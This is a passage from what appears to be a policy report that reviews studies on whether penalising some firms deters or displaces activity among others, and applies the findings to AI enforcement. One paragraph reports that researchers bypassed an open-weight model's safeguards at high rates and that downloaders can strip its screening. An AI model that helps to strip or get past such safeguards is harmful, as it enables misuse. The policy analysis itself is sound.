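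Union strength may reflect other differences between regions, such as the kind of local work. But if employers had mainly feared another OSHA inspection, the news should have had some effect in places with weak unions too. The response in strongly unionised places also seems to have lasted. Across Johnson's whole sample, the estimated reduction was about as large in the third year as in the first six months, whereas the effect among the paper mills faded quickly.

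Private lawsuits had a similar effect in the American bread industry. *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (Block, Nold and Sidak, 1978) estimated the markup on white bread in 20 large cities from 1965 to 1976, using the cost of a loaf's ingredients and an adjustment for other costs. After the US Justice Department brought a price-fixing case, markups also fell in neighbouring cities.

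Most of that deterrence came from the private lawsuits that bakers expected to follow a prosecution. Criminal fines for price-fixing were modest in those years, but customers could bring a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone who had overpaid, and claim three times the overcharge. Bakers elsewhere who saw the Justice Department's case therefore had reason to fear damages much larger than the government's fines.

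The model in the paper shows why the size of the damages matters. A cartel chooses how much to overcharge, and a larger overcharge makes customers more likely to complain and prosecutors more likely to notice. Suppose bakers sell a fixed number of loaves and could add up to 20 cents to the price of each. Every extra cent raises the chance of detection by two percentage points, and damages are three times the overcharge. At an overcharge of e cents, the expected gain per loaf is

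e − (0.02 × e) × (3 × e) = e − 0.06e².

The bakers' most profitable whole-cent overcharge is 8 cents a loaf, which leaves them an expected 4.16 cents. If the government doubles its effort, so that each cent of overcharge adds four percentage points to the chance of detection, their best choice drops to 4 cents, so they still collude but overcharge less.

Without the lawsuits, the bakers would face only a fixed fine, worth 1 cent a loaf in this example. Even if they charged the full 20 cents, where the chance of detection is 40%, the expected fine would be 0.4 cents a loaf. They would therefore charge the full amount, even if the government doubled its effort. The published article by Block and colleagues accordingly limits its conclusion to enforcement backed by a credible threat of large damage awards.

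The bread study covers one product in a few cities, and its markups are estimates. If the accused baker also sold bread in a neighbouring city, the lower price there could partly be that baker's own response, which would be specific deterrence.

A regulator's fine changed other mills' conduct without any obvious help from outsiders, but the effect was uncertain after a year. Every other response involved workers, investors or customers, and the emission cuts lasted only where investors could keep up the pressure. An AI regulator that wants a penalty to influence firms beyond its target should therefore ask who else can make the same conduct expensive for them. The American suits against OpenAI may frighten a company that sells to hospitals, because hospitals can cancel their contracts, but they are less likely to frighten someone who posts a free model and has no contracts to lose.

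### One case or many

A single enforcement case may achieve nothing, even when firms also face private lawsuits. Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, studied what companies did after another firm in their industry faced an SEC action or class action over its accounts. The data cover 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class actions from 1976 to 2006, according to the law firm Stoll Berne's summary, *Study Finds Class Actions Deter Financial Wrongdoing*.

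The study measured discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that the normal course of business doesn't explain. For example, a manager who wants to report a higher profit might record a sale before the customer has committed to it. After an SEC action or a lawsuit, other companies in the industry reduced such adjustments by between 14% and 22% of their average return on assets. A company that normally earns 5% on its assets would therefore report profits lower by about 0.7% to 1.1% of assets.

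Jennings and colleagues found that isolated enforcement in an industry had no effect on other companies, and they conclude that a regulator probably has to bring cases repeatedly to change those companies' behaviour. They also tested whether well-known targets deter more, an important assumption behind making an example of OpenAI. A more visible target had a larger effect only when it faced both an SEC action and a class action. The industry mattered more than the target, and SEC actions had more influence where competition was stronger.

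These results have two weaknesses. Unusual accruals can be a sign of manipulation, but some have innocent explanations. Accruals also tend to reverse by themselves, because a sale recorded early this year can't be recorded again next year. If the SEC acts when an industry's accounts have become especially aggressive, some of the later decline would have happened anyway.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that factories responded more strongly where the EPA hadn't acted against a similar local factory in the past five years (by 0.034 standard deviations) than where it had (0.012). This seems to contradict the idea that enforcement must be repeated. The researchers suggest that factories that had gone longer without a reminder had become more careless and so had more to correct.

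The two findings may differ because some firms deal with their regulator more often between cases. The paper mills reported monthly and were inspected about once a year. Many large factories also report their emissions and are inspected. When one such firm is fined, the others learn that an agency they already deal with is prepared to punish. A company that has never heard from the SEC about its accounts could more easily dismiss one case as bad luck. This explanation fits both results, but none of the studies tests it.

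Repeated enforcement doesn't have to fall on the worst offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that an extra sanction deters ten times as many violations when a water regulator directs it at firms that rarely break the rules rather than at frequent violators.

The reason is that keeping a threat believable takes more fines when a firm violates often. Suppose a regulator wants every violation to carry a 50% chance of a fine. A factory that commits ten violations a year will need about five fines a year, while one that commits a single violation a year will need one every two years. Frequent violators responded more strongly to a given threat, but not enough to make up for the extra fines. The calculation assumes that regulators can learn of violations with little effort, as they do when factories report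 their own. It also concerns small changes to current practice, in which regulators already punish frequent violators much more severely. Still, it suggests that a regulator who spends all its resources on a few notorious firms may be neglecting others that would comply at little cost.

In October 2013 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said the agency would pursue even the smallest violations, which is close to the opposite of making examples of a few large firms. People called this the "broken windows" policy, after the theory that police who ignore minor disorder invite serious crime. In September 2014, for example, the SEC charged 34 people and companies over late reports of their trades and holdings in company shares. Such cases are easy to prove because the filing date shows that the report was late.

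White argued that small violations can grow into large ones, and that investors and firms should feel the regulator's presence everywhere. Michael Piwowar, another SEC commissioner, objected in 2014 that if every rule is a priority, none is. A lawyer who spends a week on a late form can't spend that time on a fraud case. The SEC's enforcement chiefs moved away from the policy in 2017, after a change of leadership.

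The SEC brought a record 807 enforcement actions in its 2015 financial year, but that number measures the agency's activity, not whether anyone became more honest. To judge the policy, we would need to know whether people outside the 2014 sweep began to file on time, and also whether serious fraud became less common, since more punctual filing wouldn't show that fraud had fallen. Jennings and colleagues can't answer this because their data end seven years before the policy began. Their finding that isolated cases fail to deter supports frequent enforcement, but they studied alleged misstatements of company accounts, which are much more serious than late forms.

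### What the positive results share

In every case where other firms improved, they were close to the penalised firm in ways that made its experience relevant to them.

| Study | Enforcer and rule | Who responded | Firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimshack and Ward | The state's water regulator, pollution limits | Mills in the same state | Large mills only |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | EPA, environmental laws | Factories within 100 miles whose owners sold similar products | Listed companies only |
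| Johnson | OSHA, workplace-safety rules | Nearby workplaces in the same sector | Workplaces that OSHA later inspected |
| Block and colleagues | Justice Department and private plaintiffs, the ban on price-fixing | Bakers in neighbouring cities | City-wide prices, not individual bakers |
| Jennings and colleagues | SEC and private plaintiffs, accounting rules | Companies in the same industry | Companies with published accounts |

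The firms that responded had the same regulator as the penalised firm. A mill manager in Maine learns little about the mill's own risk from a fine in Oregon, where a different agency decides whom to penalise. The firms that responded were also subject to the same rules as the penalised firm, so a manager who read about the case could tell what to check.

The firms were also similar to one another and known to the regulator. A mill had a permit and an address, and its manager could imagine being penalised next. The cases were part of continuing enforcement, though the studies disagree about how many cases a regulator needs to deter other firms. One fine was enough to influence paper mills for a year, while isolated SEC cases had no effect.

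None of these studies tests whether penalties on large firms restrain small ones. Shimshack and Ward left out minor mills because only major ones had to report their discharges every month. Even among the major mills, the smaller ones were more likely to commit violations. Johnson's study comes closest, because OSHA inspects small workplaces as well as large ones. But its main comparison groups workplaces by sector and distance, so it doesn't show whether a small builder responds when OSHA fines a large one.

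The SEC became stricter with large companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, and the quality of financial reporting improved. *Assessing the SEC’s Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research that used this change but examined only companies above the median market value. Data on smaller companies might have shown whether stricter enforcement against large companies also affects others, but the Act changed so many other rules that the effect of enforcement would be hard to isolate.

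The factory study provides weak evidence that concentrated enforcement works less well on smaller firms. The factories that cut their emissions belonged to companies with room to adjust, such as those with more factories or larger stocks of goods. These were all listed companies, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about a business with ten employees. But a small firm may take a warning seriously and still lack the staff or money to act on it.

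## Does activity move to firms that are left alone?

Shimshack and Ward found that paper mills became cleaner after their regulator fined another mill, but they compared mills only within a state. If a fine also pushed production into another state, under a different regulator, they would have missed it. Critics of concentrated enforcement expect much more of this movement than supporters do.

Displacement is harder to measure than compliance because a researcher has to find the firms that took over the activity and estimate what they would have done without the enforcement.

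### Rivals under another regulator

In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2018) studied manufacturers on both sides of state borders that were subject to the Clean Water Act, the main American law on water pollution. The law is federal, but the states do most of the inspecting and fining, and some are much stricter than others. In 2015 regulators took about 0.5 enforcement actions per major facility in Texas and 0.1 in New York, according to an article Shimshack wrote for UVA Darden. Texas also took far more actions per violation.

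A fine on one plant can affect others through two channels. The regulatory channel is the fear of being fined, which Shimshack and Ward found among the paper mills. In the product-market channel, rivals take sales from the fined plant and discharge more waste as they increase production.

State borders help to separate the fear of a fine from the change in the market. Suppose Georgia fines a paper mill. A chemical plant in Georgia has the same regulator but different customers, so it should respond only to the fear of a fine. A paper mill in Alabama competes for the same customers but has a different regulator, so it should respond only to the change in the market. Another paper mill in Georgia has both reasons to respond, and they have opposite effects.

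Evans and colleagues found that after a fine, pollution fell at other plants under the same regulator and rose at plants in the same industry under a different one. The increase in nearby states cancelled about half of the reduction in the state that imposed the fine. If a fine in Georgia kept 100 tonnes of waste out of the state's rivers, about 50 tonnes more would enter rivers in nearby states.

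That extra pollution may be legal. If the Alabama mill had been well below its limit, it could pollute more without committing a violation. Officials who counted only violations, or only Georgia's pollution, would overestimate the benefit of the fine.

The result is more encouraging for a regulator whose authority covers the whole market. Plants in Georgia could also have taken customers from the fined mill, but pollution there fell, apparently because fear of the regulator outweighed the chance to expand.

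AI laws often cover a wider market than state water rules do. A water permit depends on where the plant stands, while the EU's AI Act also applies to providers based elsewhere that sell in the EU. A Californian developer that takes French customers from OpenAI therefore has the same regulator as OpenAI. Activity can still move to customers outside the EU, or to services that ignore European law. Ofcom's unpaid fines show that a regulator can have authority over a foreign company and still struggle to enforce it.

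#### Bribery in Vietnam

The best-known evidence of displacement between companies from different countries concerns bribery. The 1997 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires member countries to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. In 2010 the members began a stricter round of reviews, called Phase 3, of whether each country was enforcing its law.

*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) studied foreign companies in Vietnam, which had not signed the treaty. Companies from member countries, mainly Japan and South Korea, competed there with companies from non-members, mainly Taiwan and Singapore.

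Companies rarely admit to bribery, and stricter enforcement makes them less willing to talk about it. After Phase 3 began, the share of member-country companies that refused to answer a direct survey question about unofficial payments rose from 26% to 33%. Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment. They gave half the companies a list of three harmless ways to speed up registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and gave the other half the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Companies reported only how many of the items they had used, not which ones.

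Companies with the shorter list reported an average of 1.629 activities, and those with the longer list reported 1.882. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 implies that about 25% of companies had paid a bribe.

After Phase 3 began, the share of companies paying bribes fell by eight percentage points, from 30% to 22%, among those from member countries, but rose from 21% to nearly 27% among those from non-member countries. If there were 1,000 companies in each group, the total number paying bribes would have fallen only from 510 to about 490. The article also gives a decline of nearly 20 points for member-country companies, which would leave a clear net reduction.

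The decline came mainly from companies whose home countries actively enforced the law. For example, the share of British companies paying bribes fell from 45% to 24% after the UK passed its Bribery Act in 2010. Membership of the treaty alone had less effect, which suggests that companies were responding to the risk of punishment at home.

Bribery may have increased among the other companies because they used bribes to win business that their competitors could no longer safely buy. Or bribery by foreign investors may have been rising throughout Vietnam after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. In their main comparison, Jensen and Malesky assume that member-country companies would have followed the same upward trend without the treaty. If so, the treaty prevented more bribery than the eight-point fall suggests, and none of it moved to the other companies.

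#### A theory of the increase and a wider test

*“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) explains how stricter enforcement could cause the increase. In the paper's model, companies choose whether to enter a market and can pay a bribe to be sure of getting in. The more companies enter, the less each one earns.

Suppose the companies in a market share $10 million in profit equally, and entry requires a bribe of $1.5 million. If seven companies are already there, an eighth would earn $1.25 million, less than the bribe, and should stay out. If stricter enforcement then drives three of the seven away, the next company to enter would share the profit with four others and earn $2 million. The bribe costs the same as before, but paying it is now worthwhile because there are fewer competitors.

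After Phase 3 began, a larger share of new investors in Vietnam came from countries that did not enforce the treaty, as the model predicts. In data on 3,871 companies from 2006 to 2011, Crippa found that those subject to anti-bribery laws were 52% less likely than others to invest in extremely corrupt countries, but 27% more likely to invest in moderately corrupt ones.

Chapman and colleagues also found that companies from enforcing countries were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to Vietnamese businesses. The list experiment treated hiring a local firm as harmless, so it could not detect bribes that the local firm paid. Part of the apparent fall in bribery may therefore reflect companies bribing officials through local firms instead of directly.

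*Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, the Duke Center for International Development's summary of this research, describes the increase among non-member companies as large enough to offset the reduction among members. The survey percentages alone don't establish that, because the total also depends on how many companies were in each group and how much each one paid.

In *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) tested the theory worldwide, using bribery cases from 2000 to 2019. A country that prosecutes its own companies more often can look more corrupt even if those companies are bribing less. Crippa and colleagues therefore used only the 658 cases that authorities outside the company's home country were the first to pursue.

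Crippa and colleagues reasoned that displacement requires competition. A Japanese company that stops bribing leaves an opening for a Chinese company only if the two sell similar things in the same country. If the two hardly compete, any change in the gap between them should come from the Japanese company's own restraint. Crippa and colleagues estimated competition from what countries export and where they sell it, and divided pairs of home and host countries into three equal groups.

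| Competition from companies not under Phase 3 | Change in the bribery gap | Part attributed to restraint | Part attributed to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 cases | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 cases | 7 | 3 |
| High | 20 cases | 7 | 13 |

The figures are per 10,000 country pairs per year. Where competition was high, displacement was almost twice as large as the reduction in bribery, so stricter enforcement would have increased bribery overall. It would have clearly reduced bribery where competition was low.

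The split depends on assuming that companies under Phase 3 cut their bribery by the same amount everywhere. If they cut it more in competitive markets, perhaps because they withdrew from them, then some of the 13 cases were a further reduction rather than bribery that moved to other companies. The data also include only discovered bribery. The finding that competition widened the gap is therefore better supported than the claim that bribery rose overall.

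Across all countries, the gap took about four years to become consistently clear after a country entered Phase 3. The EU has had its powers over AI model providers since August 2026, so this kind of displacement could be under way but not yet measurable.

### Affiliates of the regulated firm

*Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese programme that limited energy use by the country's largest industrial energy users. The Top 1,000 programme began in 2006 and covered 1,008 companies, which together had used 47% of China's industrial energy in 2004. The government wanted these companies to become more efficient, but efficiency was hard to monitor, so local officials gave each company an energy quota and closely tracked whether it complied.

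Chen and colleagues compared these companies with other heavy energy users that the government began to regulate only after 2011. Energy use at the regulated companies fell by 13% to 16% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method, and output fell by 10% to 23%. The companies complied mainly by producing less, and their efficiency didn't measurably improve.

Many firms in the programme belonged to business groups, so the researchers used ownership records to find affiliates outside it. Affiliates in the same narrow industry increased their output by about 13% compared with similar independent companies. Affiliates that made different products didn't expand, which suggests that the groups were replacing lost production.

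The increase at an affiliate was small next to the loss at a regulated company, because affiliates were much smaller. On average each regulated company had 2.45 affiliates in its industry, each about 19.3% of its size. Their extra output, as a share of the regulated company's output, was therefore

2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6%.

The corresponding fall at the regulated company was 14.5%, so affiliates replaced about 41% of the lost output.

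Independent companies in the regulated industries but outside the programme also gained, producing on average 7% to 8% more than they otherwise would have. The original comparison's benchmark included some companies that had grown because of the programme, so it overstated the fall at regulated companies and understated the rise at affiliates. Chen and colleagues used an economic model to correct for this, and estimated the fall at 14% instead of 20% and the rise at 19% instead of 12%. With those figures, the calculation above suggests that affiliates replaced nearly two-thirds of the lost output.

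According to the model, the programme reduced energy use by about 4%, or 48 million tonnes of coal equivalent a year. The simple comparison of regulated companies with others had implied savings of roughly 100 million tonnes. Officials had looked only at how the regulated companies' energy use changed over time. They judged the programme effective, and the government later expanded it to 16,078 companies.

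The regulated companies had little time to find a better way to comply, because more efficient machinery takes years to install. One company in the programme began replacing its equipment in 2007 and saw no efficiency gains until 2011. A group that needed to meet a quota sooner could move production to a factory it already owned.

Less activity should move to other firms when regulators enforce an AI rule that requires a quick precaution than when they enforce one that bars a service altogether. If OpenAI can meet a requirement by adding a test that takes a week, it will probably run the test and keep its customers. If the only quick way to comply is to withdraw a product, its customers have to go elsewhere.

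Chen and colleagues estimate that quotas for whole business groups, instead of individual companies, would have saved 10% more energy at the same economic cost. Like SB 53's rule on affiliates' revenue, group-wide quotas would still leave independent rivals free to expand.

The study also gives some support to concentrating on large companies. In the model, tightening quotas for the same companies worked about as well as adding more companies to the programme, so a government with few inspectors would do better to tighten the existing quotas. But China's largest energy users accounted for almost half of industrial energy use, so the argument is weaker for any AI harm in which large developers have a smaller share.

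### Firms below a size threshold

Companies can also respond to a rule by staying small, or by doing more of what the rule lets small companies do. American merger rules offer a test, because companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a merger above a certain size. A reform that took effect in 2001 raised that threshold from $15 million to $50 million, according to the study *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*.

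The reform exempted smaller mergers from notification, but anticompetitive ones remained illegal, and the authorities could still investigate a $30 million merger if they heard about it. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply. Effectively all of the increase was a response to the weaker scrutiny. Before the reform, the prospect of an investigation had apparently discouraged many companies from proposing such mergers.

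Even a small merger can do a lot of local harm. If the only two dialysis clinics in a town merge in a $20 million deal, patients may have nowhere else to go. But Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann had shown an increase in mergers without showing that they harmed competition. Some mergers between rivals lower costs, so an increase in mergers doesn't prove harm.

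Wollmann's later research on dialysis answers that objection for one industry. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, made local markets more concentrated and reduced the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. The authorities policed the mergers they knew about effectively and cheaply, so the main weakness was that they didn't hear about the rest.

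These findings show that a deterrent disappears when companies know regulators aren't looking. They don't show that large mergers turned into small ones, since the additional mergers could come from companies that had never considered a larger deal. Similarly, if a regulator announces that it will pursue only large AI developers, small firms might start taking risks they had previously avoided, even if no customer leaves OpenAI.

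The exemption has since grown. The FTC adjusts the threshold every year, and in recent years the vast majority of American mergers have avoided review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021).

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examines companies that had a reason to stay small. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor test them, which was expensive. The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose outside investors held less than $75 million of shares.

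Companies under the threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders than similar companies that had no incentive to stay under it. They also reduced the number of shares that outsiders held, announced more bad news and reported lower profits. Each of these could help keep the value of outsiders' shares below $75 million. A company might normally hide bad news to support its share price, but a lower price could save these companies the cost of an audit.

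In this case the companies changed their size, and no risky activity moved from large companies to small ones. The harm to the public was lost investment and a group of companies whose controls no auditor had tested. An AI developer could respond similarly to California's threshold by training a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That might make the model less capable and therefore safer. But if the developer can reach the same capability with less computing, as DeepSeek's R1 suggests some can, it avoids the duties without reducing the risk.

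China's energy programme chose companies by their energy use in 2004, two years before the announcement, so a company couldn't leave the list by shrinking. But a fixed list misses firms that become large or dangerous later, which would matter more in AI than in steel.

### Firms with few assets

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked at whether activity moved to firms that couldn't pay for the harm they caused. In some industries, workers handle substances that may cause cancer decades later. As American courts became more willing to award damages for such diseases, small companies gained an advantage over large ones, because a small company had less to lose and might close before anyone fell ill.

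Ringleb and Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small companies grew more in industries with greater hazards. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly a fifth.

This evidence lacks an unaffected comparison group because liability increased across the country at about the same time. Hazardous industries also differed from others in ways that could favour small companies, such as changes in technology or in demand for specialist contractors. The number of companies doesn't measure how much dangerous work they did, since a thousand new firms with five workers each could account for less exposure than one chemical plant. It also doesn't show whether large companies had handed over the work or the small ones had started something new.

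Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers provides better evidence for the mechanism, because the insurance rule took effect at different times. Small producers left, which suggests that some had been in business only because they didn't expect to pay for the damage. The study doesn't show that large companies had sent the work to them, although the later research on ageing wells found transfers from large companies to small ones.

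For AI enforcement, the timing of the harm matters as well as a firm's assets. Small companies could escape liability for cancer because the disease took decades to appear. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine can harm someone the same day, while its owner is still in business. A small AI deployer may have too little money to pay, but it is less likely than a chemical contractor to close before the claim arrives.

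### Penalties, exemptions and the amount that moved

These studies measure responses to different kinds of selectivity. Small firms that a law exempts know they are safe as long as they stay small, while firms that the law covers may worry that they are next even if the enforcer has pursued only a few others. Displacement is therefore likely to be larger after an exemption, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of selective enforcement.

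Only Evans and colleagues directly measured what happens after regulators fine some plants and not others under the same law. Unfined plants under the regulator that imposed the fine polluted less. The plants that polluted more were in other states, outside that regulator's authority. None of these studies shows activity moving from a penalised firm to an unpenalised one under the same regulator.

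The anti-bribery research combines stricter enforcement of existing laws with a difference in legal coverage, since many of the competing companies came from countries that hadn't joined the treaty. The Chinese programme left smaller companies out of its quotas, and the Sarbanes-Oxley postponement was a plain exemption. The merger reform falls between selective enforcement and exemption, because the ban on anticompetitive mergers still applied to small companies but the authorities had almost stopped enforcing it.

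The lawsuits against OpenAI are closer to the fines that Evans and colleagues studied, since the laws against deception apply to every seller. SB 53 and the systemic-risk tier of the EU's AI Act are closer to the exemptions. If a small developer takes more risks because SB 53's penalties don't apply to it, the cause is the threshold the legislature set, and California's attorney general couldn't prevent the extra risk-taking by choosing different cases under SB 53.

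| Study | Cause | Who expanded or changed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Fines on particular plants | Plants in the same industry in nearby states | About 50% of the pollution reduction |
| Jensen and Malesky | Stricter enforcement for treaty members | Companies from non-member countries | Bribery up about 6 points, against a fall of 8 among members |
| Chen and colleagues | Quotas for the largest energy users | Affiliates, and independent companies in the same industries | Affiliates replaced about 41% of lost output |
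| Wollmann | Exemption of smaller mergers from notification | Competitors merging below the threshold | Sharp rise in mergers, but no measure of how many had moved |
| Gao, Wu and Zimmerman | Exemption of small listed companies | Companies that stayed under the threshold | Lower investment, with no transfer of activity measured |
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Greater liability for long-term hazards | Small companies in hazardous industries | About a fifth more small corporations |

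Only the first three rows allow a comparison between activity that stopped and activity that appeared elsewhere. They suggest that displacement can be substantial but incomplete. Evans and colleagues' estimate of 50% is the most relevant to penalties. The 41% figure for China excludes gains by independent companies, and the Vietnamese figures depend on how much bribery would have increased anyway.

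A simple formula gives the point at which displacement cancels the benefit of enforcement. Let s be the share of the lost activity that reappears elsewhere, and k the harm from each unit there relative to the harm before. Total harm falls only if

s × k < 1.

If half the activity moves, enforcement still helps as long as the activity is less than twice as harmful in its new location. If 41% moves, the limit is about 2.4 times. A tonne of the same waste probably does similar damage in similar rivers on either side of a state border, so the fines in Evans and colleagues' study were probably worthwhile on balance.

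For AI, the difference in harm could be much larger. In the earlier example of the €300,000 service, the increase was fivefold. At that rate, enforcement against the large developer would increase total harm if more than a fifth of the activity moved, which is less than half the share that moved in the water-pollution study.

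## Can open-weight developers and small deployers be deterred by penalties on others?

Activity that moves away from a large developer does less damage if whoever takes it over has also become more careful. Suppose a fine on OpenAI sends some of its users to an app that runs on an open-weight model. Those users may be about as safe as before if the app's owner read about the fine and added safeguards, but much less safe if the owner never heard of it.

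The evidence from mills, factories and workplaces suggests five conditions for a penalty on one party to deter another:

1. The second party hears of the penalty.
2. The same rule applies to it.
3. It believes the regulator could catch it.
4. It has something to lose.
5. It can still change course.

In Becker's model, the first three conditions affect the second party's estimate of p, and the fourth limits F. The fifth matters because a threat can't prevent something that has already happened. A party that clearly fails any one of the five has little reason to react, even if it meets the others.

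The paper mills met all of these conditions. They were valuable businesses under the same regulator as the fined mill, and their staff could adjust the treatment equipment within weeks. None of the studies covers an irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights.

The table applies the conditions to five parties in a case where a regulator has fined a large developer for releasing a model without proper testing. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested them on AI companies.

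| | Hears of it | Same rule applies | Believes it could be caught | Has something to lose | Can change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival large developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any time |
| Well-funded open-weight company at home | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Until it publishes the weights |
| Foreign open-weight laboratory | Yes | If it serves the regulator's market | Yes, but may doubt it could be made to pay | Foreign customers | Until it publishes the weights |
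| Anonymous person who modifies models | Perhaps | Rarely | No | Little that a fine can reach | Only for future work |
| Small deployer | Often | For advertising and labels, not model testing | Seldom | A small sum, or the whole business | Yes, quickly |

### Developers at home and abroad

A rival large developer resembles the paper mills most closely. Google would hear of a fine on OpenAI within hours. Google has the same duties as OpenAI under SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk tier, and a regulator can test its products. It also runs its main models on its own servers, so it can add safeguards to models already in use.

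For an American regulator, Amazon is an example of a well-funded domestic open-weight company. It published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Publishing weights makes a company easier to catch, because a regulator can download the model and test it without asking. The rules for open models differ slightly from those for closed ones. The EU waives some documentation requirements, and a company that publishes weights without promising anything is harder to sue for deception.

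Amazon's difficulty is with the fifth condition. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use everywhere, ban users, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. A licence doesn't restore that control. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. A fine on OpenAI in March could therefore make Amazon more careful with its next model, but Amazon could no longer repair or withdraw a model whose weights it had published in January.

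A foreign laboratory has the same difficulty and is also harder to punish. It can still take precautions before publication, as the Chinese company Z.ai did. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed stronger protection first. It published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release.

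Z.ai's precautions give little protection once the model's weights are public. The company said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring. The refusal training stays in the weights, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese models.

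Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Removing an ability should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, although someone with enough skill and computing power might train it back in.

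These decisions show that foreign laboratories can change course, but not that a penalty in California or Brussels would make them do so, since Z.ai attributed its decision to the model's own abilities. Chinese rules apply to both companies, but Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that China's main regulation on generative AI dealt more with content control and users' rights than with testing for unexpected abilities.

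A regulator has some influence over foreign developers that want to sell in its market. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro over the internet in US dollars, charging $10 per million tokens of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that wants American banks as customers has a reason to avoid a ban. But a ban on Moonshot's own service would leave the published model in use. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers, including Amazon and Microsoft, can offer a Chinese open-weight model to its customers. Moonshot risks losing its own sales, but the regulator would have to approach those hosts separately about theirs.

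Timing also limits enforcement. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, which left 12 days for outsiders to test the model and for the company to decide against publishing. Z.ai waited two weeks. The Commission can't complete a case in that time, so enforcement can deter publication only if earlier penalties lead a laboratory to expect another.

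### People who modify models, and small deployers

Penalties on others are least likely to deter an anonymous person who modifies models. Someone who removes a model's safeguards as a hobby and posts the result may know that ten states have sued OpenAI and see no connection to their own work. Under EU guidelines, removing safeguards rarely makes that person subject to a model provider's duties. They are also unlikely to be caught. Ofcom could not identify the provider of a commercial pornography site that it fined, and a free model leaves no payments to trace.

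A person who posts altered models may have a job, savings and a strong wish to stay out of prison, so the prosecution of someone else who did the same could frighten them. They would learn almost nothing about their own risk from a fine on a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Small deployers are a more mixed group. The founder of a chatbot start-up probably follows AI news, while a dentist who adds a booking assistant to a website may not. Both must obey the laws on deceptive advertising. In the EU, the start-up must also design its chatbot to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Neither has to test the underlying model as its developer does, so a fine for poor model testing gives them nothing specific to change. A fine for calling a chatbot "as good as a doctor" would give them a specific claim to avoid, and the start-up could rewrite its own advertisement the same day.

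A small deployer is more likely to expect to be caught if people with complaints can identify it. An unhappy patient can name the clinic, but a scam victim rarely knows which app to complain about.

### What a small firm can lose

Of the conditions for deterrence, large and small companies differ most in whether they have something to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether leading AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though that company did not fund the study.

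Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout considers it very implausible that any of them would be unable to pay a $20 billion judgment. Many start-ups plausibly would be unable to pay one. Mistral, a French developer, had annualised revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had about $100 million.

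Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were losing money, and most of their assets were intangible, such as algorithms and skilled staff. Each might have survived a $20 billion judgment by raising more money, but investors might have pulled out instead. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic has grown a great deal since.

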